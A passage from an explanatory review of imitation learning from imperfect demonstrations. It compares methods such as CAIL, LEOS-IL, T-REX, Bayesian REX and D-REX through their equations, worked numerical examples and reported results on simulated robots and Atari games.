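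The weights affect this loss only through their effect on what the model learns. CAIL therefore takes a trial step to see what that effect is. With $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\eta,\nu$ for step sizes, each iteration does the following:

$$\begin{aligned}\theta'&=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta,w)\\ w&\leftarrow w-\nu\,\nabla_w L_{\text{out}}(\theta')\\ \theta&\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta,w)\end{aligned}$$

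If we ignore the normalisation of the weights, the update in the middle line changes $w_i$ by $\nu\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{out}}(\theta')\cdot\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$, by the chain rule, where $\ell_i$ is the imitation loss on pair $i$ alone. A pair gains weight if learning from it would reduce the ranking error, and loses weight if it would increase the error. Once A's predicted return exceeds C's, the loss for this comparison is zero, so the comparison no longer changes the weights.

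Zhang and colleagues prove that the outer loss never rises if the gradients of the two losses point in sufficiently similar directions and the steps are small. If the outer loss is also convex in the weights, which is hard to guarantee with neural networks, the weights approach the best possible ones. These weights are best only for making the learned reward order the ranked trajectories correctly, since the outer loss does not include the policy's true return.

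Each experiment used 200 trajectories, 10 of them ranked. For Ant and Reacher (a jointed arm that must touch a target), the trajectories came equally from five policies ranging from worse than random to fully trained. In two other tasks, one simulated and one real, a robot arm had to carry a bottle around an obstacle. The table gives mean returns, and higher (less negative) is better.

| Method | Reacher | Ant | Simulated arm | Real arm |
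|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL | −7.8 | 3,826 | −62.9 | −34.3 |
| 2IWIL | −23.1 | 3,474 | −120.6 | −52.4 |
| AIRL, unweighted | −25.9 | 3,016 | −237.0 | −597.8 |
| Oracle | −4.3 | 4,787 | −35.4 | −31.1 |

CAIL's lead over 2IWIL was not statistically significant on Ant (p = 0.14) or the simulated arm (p = 0.10). When Zhang and colleagues removed the optimal policy's trajectories from the Ant data, CAIL still performed best, and its lead was significant (p = 0.007).

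The comparison also put 2IWIL at a disadvantage, because it needs scores and the data had only rankings. Zhang and colleagues spread scores evenly from 0 for the worst ranked trajectory to 1 for the best. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) similarly gave 2IWIL and IC-GAIL the demonstrator's normalised reward as the score. A policy with 80% of the best return then gets a score of 0.8, but under Wu and colleagues' definition, a state-action pair that only this policy produces has a confidence of 0. Such comparisons are therefore little guide to how 2IWIL would perform with proper scores.

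CAIL needed few rankings. On Reacher, it scored −8.0 with two ranked trajectories and −7.8 with all 200, so one comparison worked about as well as 19,900. It may have helped that Zhang and colleagues generated the 200 trajectories from only five policies. Each trajectory resembled about 40 others, so comparing two of them gave information about many more. CAIL would probably need more comparisons if the demonstrators all behaved differently.

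### Guessing who produced each action

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, start with neither scores nor rankings. Their method, LEOS-IL, needs to know only which demonstrator supplied which data. It assumes that demonstrator $i$ produces

$$p_i(x)=\alpha_i\,p_{\text{opt}}(x)+(1-\alpha_i)\,p_{\text{sub}}(x),$$

where the share $\alpha_i$, called expertise, is unknown and differs between demonstrators. All of them share the same optimal component and the same suboptimal one.

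A classifier learns to guess which demonstrator a state-action pair came from. Suppose demonstrator 1 is more expert than demonstrator 2. A pair that looks typical of demonstrator 1 is then probably optimal, because demonstrator 1 supplies more of the optimal component. The conversion from guesses to optimality is Bayes' rule, rearranged:

$$P(i\mid x)=\frac{\mu_i\big[(\alpha_i-\alpha')f(x)+\alpha'(1-\alpha_i)\big]}{\sum_j\mu_j\big[(\alpha_j-\alpha')f(x)+\alpha'(1-\alpha_j)\big]}.$$

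Here $f(x)$ is the optimality score, $\mu_i$ is demonstrator $i$'s share of the data, and $\alpha'$ is the fraction of optimal pairs expected where the score will be used. Pan and colleagues fix $\alpha'$ at 0.5.

Take two demonstrators with equal amounts of data and expertise 0.9 and 0.1. The $\mu$ terms cancel, and the formula becomes

$$P(1\mid x)=\frac{0.4f+0.05}{(0.4f+0.05)+(0.45-0.4f)}=0.1+0.8f.$$

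If the classifier gives demonstrator 1 a probability of 74%, the score is $(0.74-0.1)/0.8=0.8$. With expertise 0.15 and 0.05 instead, the formula gives $(0.425-0.35f)/(0.9-0.8f)$, which leaves far less room for error:

| Score $f$ | P(demonstrator 1), expertise 0.9 and 0.1 | P(demonstrator 1), expertise 0.15 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (certainly suboptimal) | 10% | 47.2% |
| 0.5 (the cut-off) | 50% | 50% |
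| 1 (certainly optimal) | 90% | 75% |

In the first case, the classifier would have to be wrong by 40 percentage points for a suboptimal pair to cross the cut-off, while in the second an error of 3 points is enough.

Since nobody knows the $\alpha_i$, LEOS-IL estimates them together with the score:

1. Draw a random starting value between 0.1 and 0.9 for each $\alpha_i$.
2. Train $f$ by passing its output through the conversion formula and comparing the result with the demonstrators' true identities.
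3. Set each $\alpha_i$ to the fraction of demonstrator $i$'s pairs that score above 0.5, and return to step 2.

If the estimates end up nearly equal, the procedure restarts from new random values. It also relies on the dataset containing some pairs that only the optimal policy produces and some that only the suboptimal policy produces.

The score then becomes a reward, $-\ln(1-f)$, and an agent trains on it by reinforcement learning. Meanwhile, the scoring model keeps learning, treating the agent's pairs as suboptimal and the top-scoring fraction $k$ of the demonstrated pairs as optimal. The selection of top pairs freezes once it settles, because a nearly optimal agent would otherwise confuse the scoring model. On Ant, removing this freeze cut the return from 6,085 to 2,130. Maximising the reward may not necessarily reproduce optimal behaviour, since an agent might linger on a few high-scoring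 pairs. Pan and colleagues prove that it reproduces optimal behaviour only under a condition that rules out such policies.

#### Wide and narrow expertise

Pan and colleagues simulated six demonstrators with 5,000 pairs each. In one test, the demonstrators' expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. In the other, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, so only a tenth of the data was optimal.

With the wide spread, the estimated expertise was off by less than 0.004 on average, and the scoring model classified over 99.9% of pairs correctly on the four tasks with reported classification results. With the narrow spread on Ant, the estimates ranged from 0.148 to 0.246. They put the demonstrators in the right order, but each was about 0.1 too high. Only 52% of the pairs classified as optimal were optimal, which is expected when such small errors push suboptimal pairs over the cut-off. Further training alongside the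 agent raised this to 98%.

The returns below are means over five random seeds. The last column shows GAIL trained only on the optimal pairs, which requires knowing in advance which pairs are optimal.

| Expertise | Task | Average of the data | GAIL, all data | LEOS-IL | GAIL, optimal pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.9 | Ant | 4,016 | 1,387 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| 0.1–0.9 | HalfCheetah | 9,989 | 3,036 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
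| 0.1–0.9 | Swimmer | 191 | 77 | 305 | 294 |
| 0.1–0.9 | Walker2d | 3,097 | 949 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| 0.05–0.15 | Ant | 1,816 | 1,440 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| 0.05–0.15 | HalfCheetah | 5,222 | 3,163 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| 0.05–0.15 | Swimmer | 71 | 37 | 195 | 244 |
| 0.05–0.15 | Walker2d | 1,063 | 738 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

LEOS-IL comes close to GAIL with perfect selection, and in the wide test its return is at least double that of every other method without perfect selection. However, on HalfCheetah in the wide test, LEOS-IL scores below the average of its own data. The policy that produced the optimal pairs scored 15,948, and GAIL with perfect selection falls short of that by almost as much as LEOS-IL does, so most of the loss there seems to come from the imitation step rather than from picking the wrong pairs.

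The choice of checkpoint affects some of the comparisons. The table averages the last five checkpoints of each run. By this measure, behavioural cloning scored 21 on Swimmer in the wide test, while LEOS-IL scored 305. Behavioural cloning's best checkpoint scored 329, but identifying it would have required the true reward.

Two settings also depended on knowledge that a user might lack. Pan and colleagues set $k$ to the true share of optimal pairs. On Ant in the narrow test, raising $k$ from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the return from 5,932 to 1,757. The method's own expertise estimates for that task average 0.20, so a user who trusted them would have chosen the worse value. Setting $k$ too low did much less harm, as 0.05 still gave a return of 5,888. The narrow test was similarly sensitive to $\alpha'$. At 0.4 the scoring model classified every pair as suboptimal, and at 0.6 its accuracy fell to 20%.

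#### Why it still needs an expert

The procedure separates the pairs into two groups but may swap their labels, so that an expertise of 0.9 comes out as 0.1. To detect this, an expert checks the labels of five pairs, and if most are wrong, the method flips all the labels. In tests on Ant, checking one pair worked about as well as checking five. Pan and colleagues attribute this to classification accuracy above 99%, but that figure comes from the wide test. Accuracy on Ant in the narrow test was 90%. At that level, checking one randomly chosen pair would wrongly flip every label about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.8% when using the majority of five.

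#### What the data could not test

All the simulated demonstrators drew their pairs from the same two checkpoints of a single training run. This guaranteed that the shared-mixture assumption held, so the experiments did not test what happens when it fails.

Real demonstrators have their own styles and faults. Two people might control Hopper equally well, one with short hops and one with long hops, and a classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly. If the current expertise estimates were 0.9 and 0.1, the possible scores could account for guesses of at most 90%, but the classifier's guesses would be 99%. The conversion formula would therefore push one person's pairs towards a score of 1 and the other's towards 0. The next update would move the expertise estimates towards 1 and 0, reinforcing the mistake. Asking an expert would not help, because the method only allows the two labels to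 be swapped, and both people are good.

The construction also mixed individual state-action pairs, but a person who makes a mistake must then act from the resulting state. A skilled recovery from a stumble might appear only in the weaker demonstrators' data, so the classifier would associate it with poor expertise.

### Other assumptions about bad data

RIL-Co, which Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020) introduced in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, assumes that more than half of the data is good. It trains a classifier to separate the demonstrations from an equal blend of the learner's own pairs and demonstrated pairs that already look bad. To keep a classifier from confirming its own mistakes, two of them, trained on separate halves of the data, pick the bad-looking pairs for each other. The loss is symmetric, meaning that $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ is constant.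 With such a loss, this task has the same solution as separating expert from non-expert pairs, as long as

$$\alpha-\tfrac12\kappa>0,$$

where $\kappa$ is the share of the learner's behaviour that is already expert. As the learner improves, $\kappa$ approaches 1, which is why $\alpha$ has to exceed one half. If only a tenth of the data is good, the sign reverses once $\kappa$ passes 0.2, and further training teaches the classifier to treat expert behaviour as bad.

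RIL-Co did best in its original tests when the nominal share of bad data was 20% to 40%, while GAIL tended to do better on clean data. In Pan and colleagues' later comparison, where at least half of the data was suboptimal, RIL-Co scored 102 on Ant in the wide test, far below GAIL's 1,387, though it beat GAIL on Walker2d.

VILD (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) assumes that every demonstrator first picks the optimal action, but that a less skilled one may carry out a noisy version of it. The method estimates each demonstrator's noise together with a reward. This suits someone with shaky hands, but not someone who reliably does the wrong thing. The RIL-Co experiments tested both cases. When the bad data on Ant consisted of expert actions with Gaussian noise added, VILD did at least as well as every other method. When the bad data came from half-trained policies, VILD did poorly even if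 only 10% of the data was bad. Tangkaratt and colleagues suggest this is because a half-trained policy can be very consistent, which leaves VILD no noise to detect.

A demonstrator may also be good at some parts of a task and bad at others. ILEED, from *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022), gives each demonstrator an expertise level that varies with the state. It fits these levels and the policy together by maximum likelihood, without running the robot. Pan and colleagues write that the model treats unskilled behaviour as close to random and can misjudge expertise if the demonstrators visit different states. In their tests, where the bad data came from a real policy, ILEED did about as well as plain behavioural cloning (1,428 against 1,342 on Ant in the wide test). The 2022 paper also lists the single expertise value per state as a limitation, because one value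 cannot distinguish different ways of being bad.

Other methods rely on human feedback. Pan and colleagues describe Learning to Discern (2023) as combining a small number of quality labels with a learned representation of how behaviour unfolds over time to recognise good demonstrations in different styles. PAIL (2024) uses pairwise preferences instead of quality labels.

### Two groups without labels

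LEOS-IL needs expert queries because its mixture is symmetric. Swapping $p_{\text{opt}}$ with $p_{\text{sub}}$ and replacing every $\alpha_i$ with $1-\alpha_i$ leaves each demonstrator's distribution unchanged. More unlabelled data can therefore sharpen the boundary between the groups, but it cannot be used to tell which group is better. This ambiguity resembles the earlier one between a demonstrator who maximises a reward and one who minimises its negative.

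Methods that use no labels have to assume what distinguishes good demonstrations from bad ones, and the assumption can pick the wrong group. Suppose that in 70 of 100 Hopper runs the robot stands almost still, with steady torques and a return of about 1,000. In the other 30 it hops forward unsteadily and earns about 2,500. A rule that favors the majority would choose standing still, and so would a rule that equates skill with steadiness, as VILD and ILEED do. If a person compares one run from each group and correctly picks the better one, that single label identifies the hopping runs as the ones to imitate.

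## How do preferences yield a reward that can beat the demonstrator?

A learner that imitates only the better demonstrations is limited to demonstrated behaviour. It can go further by learning what makes the better runs better. If Hopper's faster runs always rank higher, a reward that increases with speed explains the ranking, and that reward is even higher at speeds no demonstrator reached.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

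The usual way to fit such a reward is with the Bradley–Terry model. Let $\hat R(\tau)$ be the predicted return of trajectory $\tau$, which is the sum of the reward model's outputs along it. The probability of preferring trajectory $i$ to trajectory $j$ is

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\tau_i)}}{e^{\hat R(\tau_i)}+e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}}=\sigma\big(\hat R(\tau_i)-\hat R(\tau_j)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

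The scale of $\hat R$ absorbs the rationality coefficient. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each label is $-\ln\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the predicted return of the preferred trajectory minus that of the other. The derivative of this loss with respect to $d$ is $-(1-\sigma(d))$, so each label pushes $d$ up with a strength equal to the probability that the model gave to the opposite label.

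Suppose the reward model already predicts the true returns of Hopper runs A, B and C, which are 3,000, 2,000 and 0.

| Label | Probability the model gives it | Loss | Pull on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B (correct) | 73.1% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| B over A (reversed) | 26.9% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| A over C (correct) | 95.3% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C over A (reversed) | 4.7% | 3.05 | 0.95 |

Another correct label on A and C barely widens the predicted gap between them, because the model already predicts that label confidently. A reversed label on the same pair narrows the gap 20 times as much. The model assigns some probability to reversals, so the two effects cancel if about one label in 21 ranks C higher. If one in ten does, they cancel only once the gap has shrunk from 3 to $\ln 9\approx2.2$.

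With few labels, one mistake can do much more damage. If each pair has a single label and the one on A and C is reversed, no reward fits all three labels. The loss is then lowest when all three predicted returns are equal, so the wrong label cancels the two correct ones.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when no set of scores matches the data, the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model whose probabilities are closest to the real ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pairs that annotators compare more often get more weight. In one synthetic test with choice probabilities that no Bradley–Terry model could reproduce, the predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average after 131,072 comparisons, compared with 2.8 when the model's assumptions held.

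Pukdee and colleagues also point out that comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant. If segments have equal length, adding the same amount to every step's reward therefore doesn't change the predictions. It can still change the resulting policy, because Hopper's runs can end early. If every step has a negative reward, falling over quickly may be the best strategy.

### T-REX

Brown and colleagues built their 2019 method, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), on this loss. For simulated robots it works as follows:

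1. Rank the demonstrated trajectories from worst to best.
2. Pick two trajectories at random and cut a random 50-step segment from each. Label the segment from the higher-ranked trajectory as better. Repeat this to get 5,000 labelled pairs.
3. Train five neural networks with the Bradley–Terry loss, each on different random pairs. The networks see states but not actions.
4. Divide each network's output by its standard deviation, average the five, and add the simulator's usual penalty for torque.
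5. Train a policy on this reward with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The ensemble of five is meant to reduce overfitting. The torque penalty adds a little outside knowledge about the task, but Brown and colleagues found that optimising the penalty alone did not make the robots move forward.

Cutting trajectories into segments turns a short ranking into a large training set. The smallest Hopper set had nine trajectories, which form 36 pairs, so each pair supplied about 139 of the 5,000 segment comparisons. But the labels for these comparisons are not independent. If the ranking puts two trajectories in the wrong order, about 139 labels are wrong, all in favour of the same trajectory.

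#### Wrong labels from a perfect ranking

The labels that segments inherit from their runs can be wrong even if the runs are ranked perfectly. On Hopper, a 50-step segment lasts 0.4 seconds. Suppose run A is better than run B overall. A starts from a standstill, so a segment from its first half-second may be worse than a segment of B at full speed, but the training set still labels A's segment as better.

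The error rate can be high. A averages 3 points per step and B averages 2, so their 50-step segments have mean returns of 150 and 100. If segment returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50, B's segment has the higher return 24% of the time. With 200-step segments, this would fall to about 8% if steps vary independently, but each trajectory would contain fewer separate segments.

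Many of these errors cancel. Every run begins from a standstill, so the starting posture appears in both preferred and rejected segments, and the labels push its reward both up and down. A fault that occurs only in good runs is more harmful. If only the fastest runs end in a forward stumble, the segment with the stumble is preferred in nearly every comparison that includes one, and the reward model learns to assign stumbling a high reward.

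For Atari games, Brown and colleagues required the segment from the better trajectory to start no earlier than the segment from the worse one. This reduces one source of error by ruling out comparisons between the opening of a good game and the later stages of a bad one. It worked better than random pairing, perhaps also because it encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses. In the racing game Enduro, short segments were too short to score any points, so they compared whole games with most of the frames removed.

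### Results on simulated robots

Brown and colleagues produced demonstrations by training PPO on the true reward, saving the policy at regular intervals and recording one trajectory from each saved policy. They kept only the worst trajectories. The table shows the distance travelled by the best demonstration in each set and by the learned policies, averaged over 25 trials. For the "time order" column, they ranked the trajectories by when the demonstrator produced them during its training.

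| Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, time order | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 7.4 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 8.4 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 26.3 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 12.6 |
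| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 5.8 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven of the eight sets. On the smallest Hopper set it travelled four times as far, close to the 15.9 that PPO reached when trained on the true reward. HalfCheetah improved by a similar factor but stayed far below the 199 achieved with the true reward. In the nine worst HalfCheetah runs the robot crawled, and under the learned policy it crawled faster. The learned reward favored speed, but the policy never found the upright gait that would have made the robot much faster.

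On the larger Ant set, T-REX learned from better demonstrations but performed far worse than the best of them. Brown and colleagues found that T-REX's predicted returns tracked the true returns less closely on Ant than on the other robots.

The time-order results suggest that T-REX can learn from watching someone practise, without explicit judgements. However, the demonstrator was an optimisation algorithm that improved fairly steadily. A person who gets tired, or gets worse for a while after trying a new technique, would produce a less accurate ranking. The experiment also used true returns to select the worst trajectories, though not to order them.

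### Corrupted rankings

T-REX tolerated about 15% wrong pairs in a test on the nine-trajectory Hopper set, or about five reversed pairs out of 36. The gradient explains why swapping neighbours in the ranking did so little harm. The model's prediction for such a pair is close to 50%, so a wrong label produces a gradient only about as large as a correct one does, and a small change in the reward is enough to fit it. The same number of reversals between the best and worst runs would have produced larger gradients and required a much larger change in the reward.

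The labels from paid workers on Atari were a tougher test. T-REX trained on them beat the best demonstration on five of eight games, compared with seven of eight when it had the true ranking. Five of the games show how loosely the results followed label accuracy:

| Game | Accuracy of workers' labels | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 587 | 0.03 |
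| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 221 | 253 |

Performance on Beam Rider did not drop with 37% of the labels wrong, while performance on Pong got much worse with 20% wrong. Part of this difference may come from which pairs the workers mislabeled, because accuracy counts every pair equally but the loss does not. Each score is the best of three training runs, which makes the method look more reliable than it would be for a user who could not see the true score and use it to pick the best run.

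Researchers still use this approach. *TROFI* (2025) trains a reward on partial trajectories with the T-REX loss, then uses it to add rewards to a fixed dataset for offline learning. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) replace pairwise comparisons with ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". They report that their method matches or outperforms existing rating- and preference-based methods on simulated robots.

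### When is improvement guaranteed?

The T-REX experiments came without a theory of when the method should work. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, supplied one alongside D-REX, a version that creates its own rankings by adding noise to a cloned policy. They assume that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, $\hat r(s)=w^\top\phi(s)$, with the absolute weights summing to at most 1. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ is then certain to beat the average demonstration if

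$$J(\pi^*)-J(\mathcal D)>e_\pi+\frac{2\,e_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $J$ is the true discounted return, $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\mathcal D$ is the set of demonstrations, so the left side is the demonstrator's shortfall. The policy error $e_\pi$ is the largest difference between the discounted feature totals of $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The reward error $e_{\max}$ is the largest gap between the learned and true rewards in any state.

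The proof bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. Part of the shortfall comes from visiting different features than the best policy, and is at most $e_\pi$ because the weights sum to at most 1. The rest comes from errors in the reward. In the worst case, the learned reward is too low by $e_{\max}$ wherever the best policy visits and too high by $e_{\max}$ wherever the learned policy visits. This adds $2e_{\max}$ to the shortfall at each step, or $2e_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ after discounting and summing over all steps. If the total is smaller than the demonstrator's shortfall, the learned policy must be better than the demonstrator.

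#### The condition in numbers

Suppose that A is the best Hopper can do, and ignore the small torque penalty. Halving the reward gives staying upright and speed weights of 0.5 each, which sum to 1. A's reward is then 1.5 per step, and its discounted return is 150 with $\gamma=0.99$. Suppose the learned policy matches A except that it averages 0.1 metres per second slower, which makes $e_\pi=10$.

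| Demonstrator's average return (original scale) | Discounted shortfall | Reward error must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.45 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 0.20 |
| 2,800 | 10 | no error is small enough |

For the demonstrator who averages 2,000, the learned reward must be within 0.2 of the truth in every state Hopper could reach. An error of 0.3 in a single posture that neither policy visits would void the guarantee, since $10+60$ exceeds 50. The guarantee is easiest to obtain when the demonstrator is bad. A discount factor closer to 1 would not help, because the shortfall grows along with the right-hand side.

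The policy error is also hard to calculate, because doing so requires knowing the optimal policy. In the proof, it bounds how much more the optimal policy would earn than the learned one *under the learned reward*. If reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the learned reward, that amount cannot be positive, and the term can be dropped. For the demonstrator who averages 2,000, the reward error would still have to be below 0.25.

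#### What fails for neural networks

The assumption that the reward is linear is fairly easy to satisfy. The features can be the outputs of a network's second-to-last layer, and rescaling the reward brings the weights within the limit. The assumption about $e_{\max}$ is much harder to satisfy, because training constrains the network's output only on states in the demonstrations. Its output on other states can be almost anything, so policy optimisation can exploit many overvalued states.

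Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that this can happen even with plenty of data. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons labelled with the true reward, then compared policies trained on the learned and true rewards.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
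|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In each task, the learned reward gave the failed policy a higher return than the policy trained on the true reward, so the problem was the reward, not the optimiser. On the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face, so the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved further in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the head. The guarantee depends on the worst error anywhere, but accuracy on held-out comparisons only measures the average error on familiar behaviour.

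T-REX stops updating its reward before policy optimisation begins, so it cannot correct such errors when the policy reaches new states. Pan and colleagues keep updating their scoring model during policy training, partly to deal with this shift.

The condition guarantees improvement but isn't necessary for it. A reward can be badly wrong in many states and still lead to a better policy if optimisation never exploits those errors. This probably happened in T-REX's successes on Hopper and HalfCheetah, so the theorem is little help in predicting when improvement will occur.

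### How rankings narrow the possible rewards

Rankings help because they rule out rewards that demonstrations alone would allow. If the learner knows only that A is optimal, a reward that gives A a return of 1 and both B and C a return of 0 fits. That reward could not guide a choice between B and C if A became impossible, for example because of a damaged joint. Ranking B above C eliminates it. Any strict ranking also eliminates the constant reward.

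With a linear reward, each comparison has a simple geometric meaning. If $\Phi_A$ and $\Phi_B$ are the feature totals of two trajectories, preferring A requires

$$w^\top(\Phi_A-\Phi_B)>0,$$

which cuts the space of possible weights in two and keeps one side. Brown and colleagues prove that a full ranking of all policies never leaves more possible weights than knowing the best policy does. The reason is that the ranking includes every comparison with the best policy and adds the comparisons among the others.

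They also estimate how quickly the possibilities shrink. If each random comparison removes half of the remaining wrong rewards, then removing $x$% of them takes

$$k=\log_2\frac{1}{1-x/100}$$

comparisons. Seven would remove 99%, and ten would remove 99.9%.

Real comparisons are less informative than this. If the learner knows that A beats B and B beats C, adding the two inequalities gives A over C, so comparing A with C rules out no more rewards. The 36 pairs from nine ranked trajectories therefore contain at most eight independent constraints. Removing a large percentage of the volume also means less when there are many weights. The last hidden layer in T-REX's networks has a width of 256, and in a space with that many dimensions, shrinking each one by 2.7% removes 99.9% of the volume. The calculation also assumes that all the comparisons are correct. If they were applied as strict constraints,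 one reversed label would exclude the true reward, which is a good reason to use the softer Bradley–Terry loss.

Kim and colleagues give an example in which correct comparisons still lead to the wrong reward. There are three actions, and only the first has any true reward. One demonstrator always takes the first action and another always takes the third. Two more almost always take the second action and occasionally take the first, say 5% of the time. In the data, each of these other three demonstrators beats the one who takes the third action. Rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1, so giving more to one action leaves less for the others. Fitting the comparisons puts all the reward on the second action, because that explains two of the three comparisons well.

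Nobody in this example compared the best demonstrator with the mediocre ones, so the data are consistent with either being better. Adding that one comparison moves about 94% of the fitted reward to the first action. More comparisons with the worst demonstrator would not have helped, so it matters which pairs people compare as well as how many.

### Keeping several possible rewards

T-REX learns a single reward, even when many others fit the ranking about equally well. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian REX, which instead learns a probability distribution over rewards. Earlier Bayesian methods had to solve a reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward, which could take more than ten hours for an Atari game. Bayesian REX scores each candidate by how well it predicts the preferences,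 using the Bradley–Terry model with a fixed $\beta$, so it needs no reinforcement learning at this stage.

To make this fast, it first trains a network to turn each game screen into 64 features. The training combines the T-REX loss with tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the next screen or the time between two screens. It then freezes the features and samples only the weights $w$ that combine them into a reward. Each trajectory's feature totals stay fixed, so testing a new $w$ takes a few multiplications. With 66 comparisons, a laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

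Policies trained on the average sampled reward beat the best demonstration on all five games tested. The distribution of sampled rewards can also expose policies that exploit errors in the reward. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing survived until the emulator timed out. Its true score was 0, but its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best real player. Predicted returns for this policy varied widely across the sampled rewards, and their 5th percentile was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best player.

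Low percentiles indicate unfamiliar behaviour, however, which can be good. In Breakout, the 5th percentile was −370 for an excellent policy that scored 401 and 1.0 for a policy that never released the ball. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the rankings contained little evidence about how to value skilled play. Brown and colleagues then added one trajectory from each policy to the ranking, with the excellent one at the top and the idle one at the bottom. This raised the excellent policy's 5th percentile to 289 and lowered the idle policy's to −13.5.

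## Can preferences be generated from the demonstrations themselves?

T-REX needs someone to rank the demonstrations, but often nobody has done so. D-REX (2019) introduced a way for the learner to generate rankings itself. The learner imitates the demonstrator, adds random actions to make the imitation worse, and ranks the resulting behaviour lower. SSRR (2020) and LERP (2023) also add noise, but they fit the reward differently.

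### D-REX, step by step

On simulated robots, Brown and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Clone the demonstrator from a single run of 1,000 steps.
2. Run the clone at 20 noise levels, from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. At noise level $\eta$, each action is random with probability $\eta$ and is otherwise the clone's own. Five runs per level give 100 trajectories.
3. For any two trajectories, label the one with less noise as better.
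4. Fit a reward to these labels with the T-REX loss. Three networks each learn from 5,000 pairs of segments, up to 50 steps long.
5. Train a policy on the averaged reward with PPO.

The labels rest on the assumptions that the clone is better than random and that more noise makes it worse. If Hopper slows down as the noise rises, the reward model learns to assign higher reward to speed, just as it would from a human ranking. A feature that is equally common at every noise level does not help predict the labels, so the model is unlikely to use it.

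Returns vary between runs at the same noise level, so comparisons between neighbouring levels are often wrong. Suppose the average return drops by 100 with each 0.05 increase in noise, and returns at the same level have a standard deviation of 300. The noisier run then has the higher return in 41% of comparisons between neighbouring levels, but in only 8% of comparisons between levels 0.3 apart. Brown and colleagues discarded comparisons between levels less than 0.3 apart, which leaves 105 of the 190 pairs of levels.

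They also offer a theoretical argument. If the clone picks the best of many possible actions with probability $p$, the expected number of wrong actions in $T$ steps at noise level $\eta$ is $T(1-p(1-\eta))$. With $p=0.6$ and 1,000 steps, this rises from 400 without noise to 700 at 50% noise. However, the formula counts wrong actions rather than lost reward, and a single bad torque can end a Hopper run. Their extension to compounding errors gives only an upper limit on the loss at each noise level, and the loss itself need not rise when that limit does.

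### What D-REX achieved

The demonstrations came from half-trained policies. The table gives mean true returns for two robots and five of the seven Atari games. The last column shows the returns of an agent that received a constant reward of 1 per step.

| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | GAIL | D-REX | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,700 | 2,072 | not reported |
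| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 85 | 973 | not reported |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 0.3 | 95 | 69 |
| Pong | 14 | 9 | −3 | −10 | −5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 738 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 554 | 801 | 1 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on every task except Pong, including the two games left out here, but each figure comes from the best of three training runs, chosen by true return. On Hopper it scored lower than GAIL, and its standard deviation was 1,574, so some trials must have gone badly. Its very high Q*bert score came from a known loophole in the game.

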